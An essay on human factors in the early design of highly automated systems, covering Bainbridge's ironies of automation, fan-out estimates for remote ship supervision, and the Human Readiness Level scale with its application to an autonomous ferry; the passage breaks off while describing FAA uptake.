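# Human factors in the early design of highly automated systems: user involvement, readiness ratings and the cost of delay

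## What human factors work is and where it falls in a project

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they use technology, and the use of that study in design. For example, when a cooker has four burners in a square and four knobs in a row, people turn the wrong knob because they can't tell from the layout which burner it controls. The discipline also covers control rooms, vehicles, medical equipment and software, where similar mistakes can have much more serious consequences.

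Human factors integration (HFI), called human systems integration (HSI) in the United States, is the managed process of bringing human factors work into every stage of a project. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024), which guides British military purchasing, warns that people often confuse HFI with human factors itself. HFI is a management activity that draws on human factors knowledge and tracks people-related risks until somebody resolves them. When a supermarket chain installs self-checkouts, a human factors specialist can work out how high the scanner should sit. HFI gets that question asked before the chain orders five thousand machines, along with questions about how many staff the new layout needs and who will train them.

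An end user is a person who will operate, supervise or maintain the system, not the customer who pays for it. In a hospital, the nurse who sets an infusion pump and the technician who services it are end users, and the purchasing department is the customer. Some definitions are broader. NASA's *HSI Handbook* (2021), for example, counts owners, customers, designers and trainers among the humans in a system. The narrower sense is more useful here because a project can consult its customer at length without meeting any end users.

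A highly automated system does most of a task itself, while people supervise it and step in when needed. A driverless metro train, for example, starts, stops and opens its doors by itself while staff in a control room watch over the line. Function allocation means deciding which tasks the machine does, which tasks people do, and how control passes between them. With cruise control, the car holds its speed while the driver steers and watches the road, and the driver can take back control of the speed by touching the brake.

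### From concept to operation

British defence projects run through concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, service and disposal. NASA projects run from Pre-Phase A (concept studies) to Phase F (closeout). The names differ, but the decisions come in a similar order, which I illustrate with an imaginary city that wants a driverless metro line.

At the concept stage, the city and its engineers decide what the line is for and what broad form it will take, including whether any staff will ride on the trains. That last decision is already function allocation, even if nobody calls it that. Human factors specialists have no design to test yet. Under Ministry of Defence guidance, they study the systems already in use, checking accident and near-miss records and noting good features as well as faults. They also describe who will operate and maintain the new system, and run an early human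 factors analysis, often as a workshop, which lists people-related risks and scores each for probability and impact. The stage ends with concept freeze, after which the basic concept changes only by formal request. If the city has settled on unstaffed trains by then, adding an attendant later means reopening the train design, which has no cabs, and the station plans and wage bill, which assume no crew.

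During assessment, engineers turn the concept into requirements and choose a supplier. Human factors specialists carry out task analysis, a structured description of what a person must notice, decide and do to complete a task, such as a controller's response to a train that has stopped in a tunnel. They use it to estimate workload and to write requirements specific enough to test the supplier's system against. *Human Factors Integration (HFI)*, a 2016 slide set by Anthony and Boardman of the ministry's HFI team, gives "The system shall be easy to use" as an example of a bad requirement. A better one names a task, a time limit and the conditions. Signing the contract has much the same effect as a "freeze", though the ministry's guidance doesn't use that term. After signing, the two sides must negotiate whether a new requirement falls within the original scope and price, and amend the contract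 if it doesn't.

Detailed design, which belongs to the demonstration phase in British defence projects, settles the screens, alarms, controls and software logic. Human factors specialists build mock-ups and simulations, watch representative users work with them, and return to the analysis when the trials reveal a problem. NASA requires its human spaceflight programmes to repeat such tests throughout development, reasoning that they expose problems while changes are still affordable. The design is commonly frozen after the critical design review, which the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes as the check on whether a system can go into fabrication. From then on, the detailed design too changes only by formal request. Fixing an alarm that controllers misread may still involve only a few lines of software, but the supplier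 has tested other functions against those lines and the trainers have written a course based on them.

By manufacture and acceptance, specialists are checking whether people using the finished equipment meet the performance targets. If they do not, the cheap changes left are to procedures, training and the choice of who does the job. In an example from the Ministry of Defence, a design turns out to fit only a limited range of body sizes, and the project accepts this. Those responsible for personnel then have to manage the limit through recruitment and selection, which reduces the pool of possible operators.

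Once the system is in service, human factors specialists collect reports of where people struggle with it, which inform upgrades or the design of the next system. Tunnels and cabs are nearly permanent by then, but software is easier to change, which is partly why some people argue for releasing it early. There is surprisingly little evidence on how steeply the cost of a fix rises from stage to stage.

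### The Technology Readiness Level

Before freezing a design, engineers want some assurance that its technology will work. They usually measure this by Technology Readiness Level (TRL), a nine-level scale of how mature a technology is. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* says that Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived a seven-level version in 1974. The nine-level version followed in the 1990s and spread across industry. The National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels* gives a compact version, paraphrased here.

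| TRL | What the project has shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, observed and reported |
| 2 | A concept or application on paper |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function |
| 4 | Components that work in a laboratory |
| 5 | Validation at laboratory scale |
| 6 | A pilot-scale prototype that works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A full-scale prototype that works in a relevant environment |
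| 8 | The completed system, through test and demonstration |
| 9 | The system in operation |

A readiness rating applies to a particular design. The fuel cells on the space shuttle were rated level 9, but according to NASA, an engineer's idea for a major improvement to them would start again at level 1. The GAO wants a technology to reach at least level 6, and preferably 7, before product development begins. It warns that a project whose technology is still below level 7 at its preliminary design review risks approving a design that will not stay stable.

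None of the nine descriptions includes an operator, so a prototype could reach level 7 with its own engineers operating it. The Human Readiness Level is an attempt to fill this gap with a parallel nine-level scale of how ready a system is for safe and effective human use.

### Why automation raises the stakes

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more a system does by itself, the more its designers need to worry about people. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants. In her account, a designer who thinks of operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operator's job is then an arbitrary collection of tasks to which the designer has given little thought.

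In practice, the operator is left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Automating the easy routine work also removes the practice that kept the operator ready for the hard part.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. *Automation*, a 2003 design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, recommends no more than 20 minutes of pure monitoring at a stretch. That figure comes from laboratory studies of people who had other tasks to do at the same time, so it is a cautious working limit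 rather than a fixed limit on human attention.

Taking over requires situation awareness, which means understanding what the system is doing and what it is about to do. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm does not have that time and must act on very little information. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled.

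Loss of skill makes this worse. Experienced operators shift a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while novices overshoot and make it swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. That person takes over when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

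Another problem is over-reliance, or complacency, in which people trust the automation more than it deserves and stop checking it. According to the FAA, consistently high reliability may lead users to monitor less carefully, so good engineering can add to the problem. Even careful checking has limits. If a company installs a computer because it makes a certain decision faster and better than a person, the company cannot expect a person to verify each decision as it happens.

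Bainbridge's five-page paper draws on other people's experiments and occasional anecdotes, such as one about a plant where operators switched to manual at night unless managers were present. It explains how things go wrong but not how often. The FAA standard, published twenty years later, draws on more laboratory and simulator studies with similar findings on attention, skill and trust, so the mechanisms look sound.

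Bainbridge's remedies bear on the timing of human factors work because none of them is easy to add to a finished system. Bainbridge suggests a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Where people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should decide at a pace and by methods they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not exist. These remedies affect staffing, budgets and the basic division of labour, and engineers who are optimising for efficiency will not arrive at them by accident. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the largest investment in training. This is a problem for a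 project whose business case rests on employing fewer people. The US National Research Council's committee report *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) makes the related point that pressure to cut staff drives automation, yet some automation creates work because somebody has to monitor the automation as well as the system.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticise the standard remedies of human factors, which they list as training, procedures, design and automation. They draw on Bainbridge's idea that a solution can enlarge the problem it is meant to solve. If that criticism is fair, involving human factors specialists early does not by itself guarantee a better system.

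### "Too little, too late"

The complaint that human factors work comes "too little, too late" is decades old and has led to whole programmes. The US Army introduced MANPRINT (manpower and personnel integration) in 1984. NASA quotes General Max Thurman on its aim: "We must quit manning the equipment and start equipping the man." By Anthony and Boardman's chronology, the British Army adopted MANPRINT in the late 1980s, and an initiative across all three services soon followed, renamed human factors integration (HFI). The Ministry of Defence now makes HFI compulsory in every acquisition project. Yet the complaints continued. In 2007 the National Research Council listed failure to consider human factors early enough first among the reasons systems fail, though it based the list on a committee's judgement, not a count of cases. In 2016 Anthony and Boardman were still describing users who arrive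 too late, suppliers who grow less willing to hear from them for fear of delay and expense, and an understanding of the requirements that peaks when there is no scope left for change. Their slides give no data for these claims, but they were describing their own ministry's projects.

### Three positions

The current disagreement is about how to fix the problem. One position is to start human factors work at the concept stage and involve end users throughout, so that they inform, test or help decide the design. Another is to use formal readiness ratings, under which a project cannot claim the next level until it has produced specified evidence that people can use the system safely and effectively. The third is to release an early version, watch how people use it, and revise it. Some projects combine these approaches, but they rest on different assumptions.

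People disagree about whether anyone can know what users will need from a system that does not exist yet. The National Research Council describes an "envisioned world" problem, in which designers dwell on the benefits of a new technology and fail to foresee the complications it will bring. Those who favour an early start think that analysis and prototypes can overcome much of this problem, but those who favour early release doubt it. Three other questions are whether a late fix really costs so much more than an early one, and whether that holds for software; whether ratings and gates make project teams find out if people can use their system, or mostly produce documents; and who is exposed to undiscovered faults when makers release an unfinished system to learn from its use.

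## The case for starting human factors work at the concept stage

The argument for starting early is that some design decisions are hard to change later. By concept freeze, engineers have usually settled the function allocation, the staffing and the information that operators will receive. Human factors specialists who join after that can improve screens, rewrite procedures and extend training, but they can't easily add sensors to provide missing information or add staff beyond the budget.

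In 2007 the National Research Council's committee made a stronger case than most for starting early. It concluded that early attention to how and where people will use a system can have "orders-of-magnitude impacts" on performance, while work left until the test stage brings "only small-percentage improvements" at best. The committee gave no measurements for either claim, so both are its judgement. It also conceded that nobody can capture every requirement at the start, and it thought that fixing requirements before anyone understands them was as risky as leaving them blank. It wanted projects to state requirements first as broad capabilities and add detail in stages, an approach it called the incremental commitment model.

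Stig Ole Johnsen and colleagues at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, have made the same case for oil and gas platforms and for ships run from shore. In *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, Johnsen and Aminoff (2024) point out that operators who move to a control room lose the vibrations, sounds and smells they used to rely on, and must depend on digital systems instead. In *Human Factors and safety in automated and remote operations*, a review of the safety literature, Johnsen and Winge (2023) describe a case in which remote operators could not tell whether a pump was running. They also could not see the position of certain cargo valves or move them, so they had to contact somebody on site. A better screen would not have helped, because there was no signal to show on it. At the Tosco Avon refinery, where an accident killed one person and injured 46,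 workers could read some temperatures only at panels beside the equipment, which put them close to the danger.

### The early methods

Several methods work before there is a design to test. Johnsen and Aminoff describe most of them and match them to the stages of ISO 11064, a standard for control centres. Suppose a shipping company wants a fleet of uncrewed coastal cargo ships, supervised from a room on shore.

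Specialists begin by studying how people do the work now. They sail with crews and interview them to learn what crews notice and do that no manual mentions. For example, an engineer may hear a pump struggling well before an alarm sounds. The specialists then describe the context of use, which covers who does what, in what conditions and with what information. For the shipping company, this description would include a list of everything the crew sees, hears or feels that a sensor would have to detect instead. The company needs that list before it specifies the ship's sensors. Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, also stress the need to understand existing work, drawing on two projects to automate drilling.

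Task analysis then breaks down the jobs that matter most for safety. If a ship loses engine power in a narrow channel, somebody has to notice, work out which way it is drifting, decide whether to anchor or call a tug, and act before it runs aground. The analysis is rough at this stage, but it produces a table listing each task's cue, decision, action and available time. If the ship could be aground in three minutes and the operator might be busy with another ship, the company finds the problem before it has ordered anything.

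Function allocation uses the same table. The company might decide that a ship without power should drop its anchor automatically unless the operator stops it. It also has to decide what the operator needs to know when taking control. The company can then list who does what and work out what equipment and staff it needs. In this case, it needs an anchor that works without a crew and someone who can reach the ship afterwards.

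Specialists can test the allocation on paper with scenarios, which are short accounts of particular situations, such as fog, a failing radio link and a fishing boat that does not answer. They build these from past successes and failures, then go through them with mariners and engineers, asking at each point who knows what and who acts. This gives them a list of gaps in the allocation and a set of situations to reuse when they test the finished system. The National Research Council noticed that much of what specialists learn from interviews and observation stays in their heads. Scenarios help by putting some of this knowledge in writing, so that designers and funders can read it and argue about it.

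The next step is to make rough prototypes, such as paper sketches or simple on-screen mock-ups. Mariners try to carry out tasks with them while specialists note what information the mariners look for and fail to find. The specialists then revise the information requirements, and often the task analysis and the allocation too. For example, if a mariner keeps asking for the view astern, the design is missing a camera, and at this stage the designers can add one by changing a drawing.

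Part-task simulation recreates one piece of the job closely enough to measure it, without building the rest. For example, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), in *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels*, used a simulator to compare how experienced navigators and gamers supervise ships. They also compared supervising one ship with supervising three, 5 minutes of passive monitoring with 30, and a 20-second window for acting with a 60-second one. The shipping company could use a similar experiment to estimate response times and error rates while its ships are still being designed.

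A project does not need to apply all of this to every part of a system. The National Research Council's committee noticed that human factors teams tend to insist on a complete analysis, and advised them to concentrate on risks that are reasonably likely and serious.

### How many ships can one person supervise?

This may be the shipping company's most expensive early question, since the answer determines how many operators it employs. Robotics researchers have a simple estimate called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can carry on without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it, including the time spent thinking. The formula is:

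Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The inputs for the shipping company are invented. If a ship can run for 45 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes 5 minutes, fan-out is 45 ÷ 5 + 1 = 10. While the first ship runs by itself, the operator can attend to nine others before returning to it.

This assumes that no ship ever waits for attention. In practice, a ship waits if the operator is busy with another one, or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

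Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If ships wait 5 minutes on average, the result is 45 ÷ 10 + 1 = 5.5, so one operator can supervise five ships.

A cut of nearly half is in line with what Cummings and Mitchell found. They had 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones using one of four versions of the control software. When they put the measured delays into the formula, the estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version. Failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 63 per cent of the delay in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

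The last correction is for workload. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. In each 55-minute cycle, one of the company's ships runs for 45 minutes, waits for 5 and needs an operator's attention for 5. Each ship therefore takes up about 9 per cent of an operator's time, and five take up 45 per cent. Operators also have to talk to harbours, plan voyages and keep logs. If this fills another 30 per cent of the shift, an operator with five ships is busy for 75 per cent of the time and one with four ships for about 66 per cent, so the company has to limit each operator to four.

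Suppose the fleet has 40 ships, and the company must employ six people for each console to staff it day and night, allowing for leave and training.

| Estimate | Ships per operator | Consoles | Operators to employ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fan-out | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| Corrected for waiting | 5 | 8 | 48 |
| Corrected for waiting and workload | 4 | 10 | 60 |

A company that relied on the basic estimate would build a control room less than half the size it needs and budget for 24 salaries instead of 60. It would also need space for other staff. EMSA's *CMOROC / Project Summary* (2023), from the European Union's maritime safety agency, lists a fleet supervisor, remote engineers and a system administrator alongside the remote navigators.

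If the company discovers its mistake once the ships are in service, better screens will not correct it. Even an alarm display that eliminated all waiting would leave the limit at four ships because of the workload ceiling. Ships that could run for 90 minutes without attention would raise the limit to eight, but this neglect time depends on the sensors, backup systems and automation that the company chose at the concept stage.

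Other inputs would make late work look better. If the operators had no other duties, a display that cut the average wait from five minutes to two would raise the number of ships from five to seven, a 40 percent increase. Cummings and Mitchell's experiment also suggests that displays matter a great deal. Three of their four versions gave the operator the same actions and differed only in how they presented the schedule and what advice they gave. People struggled with the version that recommended schedule changes because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, though, so the differences are uncertain.

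The formula has other weaknesses. It uses averages, so it doesn't account for the fact that two ships may get into trouble at once. Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction time grows as people supervise more robots, because they have more to remember. Cummings and Mitchell present their version as an upper limit, not a prediction, and nobody in their experiment supervised more than four drones. An operator can also have too few ships. Johnsen and Winge found that staff in remote operations centres for oil and gas reported low workloads and wanted more to do.

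In practice, operators have started with small numbers of vessels and worked up. According to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, Massterly, which supervises ships from shore in Norway, received approval for one vessel in July 2025 and for two per operator that October. In February 2026 it began a trial with three, while bridge crews were still on board.

### Does poor design cause 50 to 80 per cent of accidents?

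Johnsen and Aminoff support the case for early work by stating that poor human factors design has been a root cause in 50 to 80 per cent of accidents. They attribute this range to research on the oil and gas industry and cite two 2023 papers, both co-written by Johnsen.

One of these, *Challenges and emerging practices in design of automation* (Vatn, Johnsen and Saghafian, 2023), is an interview study with 14 experts and contains no accident percentage. The other, Johnsen and Winge's review, gives a figure of about 50 per cent, based on two earlier studies. Kinnersley and Roelen (2007) reviewed accidents in aviation and the nuclear industry and concluded that about half had root causes in design. Moura, Beer and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from past accidents to improve system design*, classified 238 major accidents from various industries under a common framework. Johnsen and Winge report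 that design failure was the most frequent contributing cause in that study, at around 60 per cent. They also cite a study that linked 30 to 40 per cent of hydrocarbon leaks on Norwegian offshore installations to design.

Neither of the two papers contains the figure of 80 per cent. An earlier paper by Johnsen, *Are Cognitive and organizational human factors missing from the blunt end*, gives a range of 40 to 90 per cent for human factors as a root cause, which is a broader category than poor design.

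Even the lower figure needs care. Johnsen and Winge say both studies are about design in general, whereas Johnsen and Aminoff refer to human factors design. A contributing cause is also weaker than a root cause. Major accidents tend to have several causes, so if design contributed to 60 per cent of them, other causes may still have contributed to more than 40 per cent. The percentages also leave out systems that had similar design faults but no accident, so they cannot show how many accidents better design would prevent. Still, reviewers have found design among the causes of roughly half the accidents they examined in several industries. This is a good reason to take design seriously, but it doesn't show when a project should bring in human factors specialists.

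Evidence from drilling bears more directly on timing. *Missing focus on human factors* (2018), a paper on safety management in the petroleum industry, cites research on new automated drilling technology that needed substantial rework because its designers had paid too little attention to human factors. These individual cases don't show how often late human factors work leads to rework.

### Why organisations put the work off

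Many organisations accept the argument for early work but still defer it. For *Human factors integration in complex systems* (2025), Almazrouei, Camelia and colleagues looked for the reasons at a company that develops missiles and guided weapons. They interviewed 12 people, chosen for their roles and experience, including systems engineers, project managers, a procurement associate and a retired brigadier general. They held each interview face to face, drawing on a list of 19 questions, then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

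Most of the interviewees could name benefits of human factors work, such as fewer errors and easier maintenance, but one said the company had no human factors specialists. Clients did not usually provide human factors requirements, and suppliers were reluctant to add any unless the buyer asked, because they expected complications and extra cost. Procurement staff saw human factors as a technical matter outside their commercial job.

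Systems engineers often wrote the concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system, without hearing from those people. End users generally came in at design reviews and acceptance tests, when changes were harder to make. Engineers used task analysis selectively and often as an afterthought. Some interviewees also had doubts about involving users more closely. One wanted them to contribute to design principles but stay out of the details, and others expected conflicts between users and engineers over what the system should do.

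The study covers one company and relies on what its staff said. It did not compare projects that involved users early with projects that did not, so its findings help explain why people defer human factors work but cannot show what the delay costs.

Hiring human factors specialists might not be enough. In *Exploring the Social and Organisational Aspects of Human Factors Integration*, Waterson and Kolose interviewed 20 people at a British engineering company with a large defence business. The company's human factors team was about ten years old, and legal and safety rules made much of its work compulsory. Interviewees still said that many managers did not understand what the team did, and that people could see its work as too expensive or slow. A safety engineer described human factors as a "fluffy bolt on part of the project design". Others said that attitudes had improved as colleagues saw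 results. The team's leader supplied the list of potential interviewees, so attitudes across the company may have been less favourable than those reported.

The experts whom Vatn and colleagues interviewed described more practical obstacles. Early work takes time and money, and users with relevant experience can be hard to find at that stage. Designers of safety-critical systems are also reluctant to touch equipment that already works, so they add each new function as a separate system and leave the operator to cope with the combination. The experts were sure that poor design costs more in the end, but Vatn and colleagues noted a lack of clear calculations to prove it.

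*Persons in the Processes* (Hardman, Colombi and colleagues, 2009) reports a related explanation from engineers at a large American company. They said human requirements would never get full consideration in trade-offs until somebody could express them in numbers, because objective performance measures always take priority when contracts are at stake. This is a practical reason to make a rough fan-out estimate early. A project manager can easily agree that operators need a manageable workload and then do nothing about it, but an estimate of four ships per operator and 60 salaries has to go into the budget.

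## The case for rating human readiness on a nine-level scale

An estimate of 60 salaries is hard to ignore because somebody has to budget for it. Advocates of readiness ratings want all human factors work to be as hard to ignore, so they propose that every project report a Human Readiness Level (HRL) beside its Technology Readiness Level (TRL). A manager who asks whether the technology works would then also learn whether people can use it.

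The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), an American professional body, defines the human readiness level (HRL) in the standard ANSI/HFES 400-2021. HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (draft, early 2021) sets out nine levels that match the nine technology readiness levels (TRLs) one for one. The scale rates the technology's readiness, so a system can have a low HRL even if its operators are well trained and alert.

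### From a conference panel to a standard

Hector Acosta proposed the idea in 2010 during a panel at a meeting of the Aerospace Medical Association, according to *Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale* (See, 2020). Judi See, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, chaired the committee that wrote the standard. Also in 2010, Eric Phillips, whom Acosta supervised at the Naval Postgraduate School, turned the idea into a nine-level scale for his master's thesis. Fifteen specialists in human systems integration (HSI) and defence purchasing commented on the scale. They thought it would help with planning and risk management but wanted fuller descriptions of the levels.

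In a second thesis, in 2014, Michael O'Neil designed a scheme for the US Coast Guard that rates each human domain, such as training or staffing, separately. Each domain gets a score from 1 to 5 for its effect on the whole system's performance, and a mark for whether the work is behind, level with or ahead of the project. The single-number scale was adopted instead. Mica Endsley, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, promoted it, and two working groups worked out the details. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved the result in September 2021, according to HFES's *Technical Standards*.

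Not everybody wanted a separate scale. Sandia interviewed 26 of its designers and developers, who saw value in the idea but asked for it to be built into the tools they already used. *Systematic Approach to Assessing the Readiness of a Technology* (Austrian, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Sandia offered four options, staff preferred a TRL with human questions added. This would have reduced paperwork, but it would also have hidden any difference between the two ratings, which is what advocates of the HRL most want managers to see.

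### The nine levels

HFES divides the levels into three phases. The table paraphrases them beside the US defence department's version of the TRL.

| Phase | Level | Human readiness | Technology readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 1 | Basic human abilities, limits and risks relevant to the idea | Basic principles |
| | 2 | Design guidelines, first task descriptions and measures of performance | A concept or application |
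| | 3 | Requirements drawn from task analysis and users' needs | Proof of concept |
| Demonstration | 4 | Models, mock-ups and tests of single tasks | Components that work in a laboratory |
| | 5 | Prototype tests in realistic simulations of part of the job | Components that work in a relevant environment |
| | 6 | A mature design, after tests in high-fidelity simulation or the real setting | A prototype that works in a relevant environment |
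| Full-scale testing and use | 7 | Tests of the final development system by representative users where it will operate | A prototype that works in an operational environment |
| | 8 | Approval of the production system after tests in real operations | The completed system, through test and demonstration |
| | 9 | Successful use in service, with continued monitoring of people's performance | The system, proven in operation |

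Most of the early methods belong to the first five levels. The imaginary shipping company's interviews with crews would count towards HRL 2, and its table of cues, decisions and available times towards HRL 3, where experts also compare candidate function allocations. A paper mock-up would belong to HRL 4. From there, the equipment, setting and participants in the tests all become more realistic. Up to HRL 4, a team can try its ideas on students or colleagues. By HRL 5 the users must be independent of the design team, and by HRL 6 they must fully represent the intended operators and deal with emergencies as well as routine work. HFES regards the human side of the design as essentially finished at that point.

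Each level has a list of yes-or-no questions. Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield list 39 for the first four levels in *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design*, with four at HRL 1, six at HRL 2, fifteen at HRL 3 and fourteen at HRL 4. One question at HRL 1 is whether the team has identified likely situations of use. One at HRL 2 is whether it has studied how people perform with older or comparable systems, and one at HRL 3 is whether it has engaged and funded the specialists it needs. Austrian and colleagues count 100 questions across the whole scale.

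A project must meet the exit criteria for its current level before it may move up. For HRL 1, the team must have identified how people will be involved with the proposed technology and described this in basic terms. The supporting evidence is documentation of relevant human characteristics, possible situations of use, likely performance problems and basic research findings. For HRL 2, the team must have settled its main principles for design and training, and documented the tasks of each type of user, the likely errors and misuses, and the first measures of successful performance.

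One or more "human systems experts" assign the rating. HFES expects them to have specific training or experience in human factors, HSI or a related field, and typically an advanced degree or certificate. They decide which questions apply to the project, answer them, and justify their answers in writing. In the US Army case that Handley and colleagues describe, the rating was the last level at which every answer was yes. For example, if every answer is yes through HRL 4 but one is no at HRL 5, the project is at HRL 4.

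### When the two ratings differ

A technology readiness level (TRL) that is higher than the human readiness level is a warning sign for the project. HFES rates the risk higher as the gap widens, and more severely once the technology reaches TRL 6, because engineers usually freeze the design at TRL 7.

| HRL behind TRL by | Risk at TRL 5 or below | Risk at TRL 6 or above |
|---|---|---|
| One level | Medium | High |
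| Two levels | High | Very high |
| Three levels or more | Very high | Very high |

Suppose the shipping company has demonstrated its navigation system on a trial ship, which puts it at TRL 6, but has only reached task analysis for the people on shore, which is HRL 3. The gap is three levels and the risk is very high. The company could close the gap by paying for operator trials before it builds anything more, or it could hold the technology back until the human work catches up. The rating is meant to prevent a third course, in which the engineers carry on and the operators first see the system after the freeze.

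The draft's text and coloured chart disagree about when the stricter grades begin. The table above follows the text, but the chart is one grade milder in three places. For example, a project at TRL 6 and HRL 5 is at high risk in the text but medium risk in the chart. This matters because TRL 6 is the last level before the freeze. HFES explains its reasoning for the grades but gives no data on how projects with such gaps between TRL and HRL turned out.

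Early on, it is usually safe for the HRL to be one or two levels ahead of the TRL. A software team can reach HRL 4 or 5 by testing screen mock-ups with users while the program is still at TRL 2 or 3. But a project cannot reach HRL 7 before TRL 7, because the tests for HRL 7 need operational hardware and software.

Advocates often illustrate the danger with the Stinger, a portable anti-aircraft missile that the US Army fielded in the 1980s. In See's account, the designers aimed for a particular probability of destroying the target and assumed that the soldier would perform perfectly. But firing the weapon took 18 separate steps, which soldiers found too complicated, and when they operated it the actual probability was 30 per cent lower than the designers' goal. See argues that an HRL rating would have exposed the problem before fielding.

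The example clearly shows why a TRL is not enough, but it is weak evidence. See's source is a single newspaper report from 1986, and it is unclear from the slides whether "30%" means percentage points or a proportion of the intended figure. The label "fielded at TRL 9" was also applied later, because the nine-level TRL dates from the 1990s. Any trial with ordinary soldiers would probably have revealed that 18 steps were too many, but the example does not show whether a rating would have made the Army hold such a trial or act on it.

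### An autonomous ferry, rated after the fact

More recently, Johnsen and Aminoff used the scale to assess a Norwegian project to build an autonomous passenger ferry with a control room on shore. They wanted to see how well the project's work so far matched good human factors practice, and to guide the next steps.

The project met HRL 1 and HRL 2 only in part, although its technology was at TRL 4 to 5 and it had done extensive human factors and human-centred design work. A project reaches a level only if every answer is yes, so this one had not reached HRL 1.

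Johnsen and Aminoff attribute the shortfall to the team not having recorded its human factors work systematically or organised it in line with the scale. They do not list the questions that the project failed, so it is hard to tell how much of the work had not been done and how much had only not been written up. The difference matters to a project manager, who can fix missing documentation in a few weeks.

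The project then filled the gaps, using the standard's questions as a guide. For HRL 1, it described how remote monitoring of a ferry changes the operator's role, what makes supervision difficult, and where people and the AI may fail to work together. The additions for HRL 2 were more practical. They included design principles for the passengers' experience, a record of possible errors and misuse, and guidelines on alarms, interaction with the AI and the information remote operators need. The project also added a first set of measures, covering situation awareness, workload, how accurately operators understand the system, how far they rely on the automation and how usable they find it.

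To reach HRL 3 next, the project planned to look for hazards systematically and judge its design concepts against those measures. HFES rates a project at HRL 2 as high risk if its technology is at TRL 4, and very high risk if it is at TRL 5.

Johnsen and Aminoff conclude that the scale is especially useful to technology-minded teams with little human factors expertise, such as start-ups and university groups. They say it gave the ferry's interface designers a better understanding of safety methods and that it raises the subject of training and maintenance staff early. A good checklist could plausibly have these benefits. But they report no second, independent rating and no change to the ferry, and they call the scale "cost-efficient" without giving any costs.

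I think the scale's defenders are right, up to a point, to want work documented, though a sceptic could take the ferry as proof that the scale penalises good work for lacking the right paperwork. As the National Research Council's committee noticed, much of what specialists learn stays in their heads, and a long ferry project will lose some of those specialists before it finishes.

### Fitting the scale to control rooms

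The HRL scale is generic, and the Norwegian oil and gas industry already has its own ways of designing control rooms. Johnsen and Aminoff therefore matched the levels to the phases of ISO 11064, the control-centre design standard.

| ISO 11064 phase | HRL | What the project should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| A. Clarification | 1 to 3 | Scope, lessons from existing systems, safety-critical tasks and a first function allocation |
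| B. Analysis | 4 | Updated task analysis and allocation, rapid prototypes and a test plan |
| C. Conceptual design | 5 | A functional prototype, revised screens and a report on user tests |
| D. Detailed design and building | 6 to 8 | Procedures and manuals, full user tests, integration tests and acceptance |
| E. Operation | 9 | Periodic evaluations and control of changes |

Three of the nine levels fall in the first phase, which Johnsen and Aminoff consider especially important because it sets the scope of everything after it.

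They add CRIOP, a Norwegian method for reviewing control rooms, whose name comes from "crisis intervention and operability". Reviewers first go through checklists of good practice on matters such as the room's layout and safety measures. Operators and experts then choose a few safety-critical scenarios and work through them together, asking how people would cope. This comes closer to how people do the work than the checklists, which describe it as planners imagine it. Any weaknesses go into an action plan.

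In this combination, ISO 11064 sets out the tasks a project should do, the HRL specifies the documents needed to prove it did them, and CRIOP is used to check whether the results are good. Johnsen and Aminoff also expect the documents to help companies meet the European Union's requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI. This division of labour is sensible but so far only a proposal. The ferry had not yet had its CRIOP review when they wrote.

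### Who has taken it up

The FAA had experienced late human factors work on STARS, its replacement for controllers' radar displays. It paid for a study of how the scale would fit its purchasing process. Austrian and colleagues reviewed 99 policy and guidance documents and found 45 that might hold evidence about human factors. They found a place in those documents for 91 of the 100 HRL questions. Of the other nine, six concerned living conditions and survival under attack, which do not apply to air traffic systems, and three concerned task analysis with the production system and changes to a system already in service.

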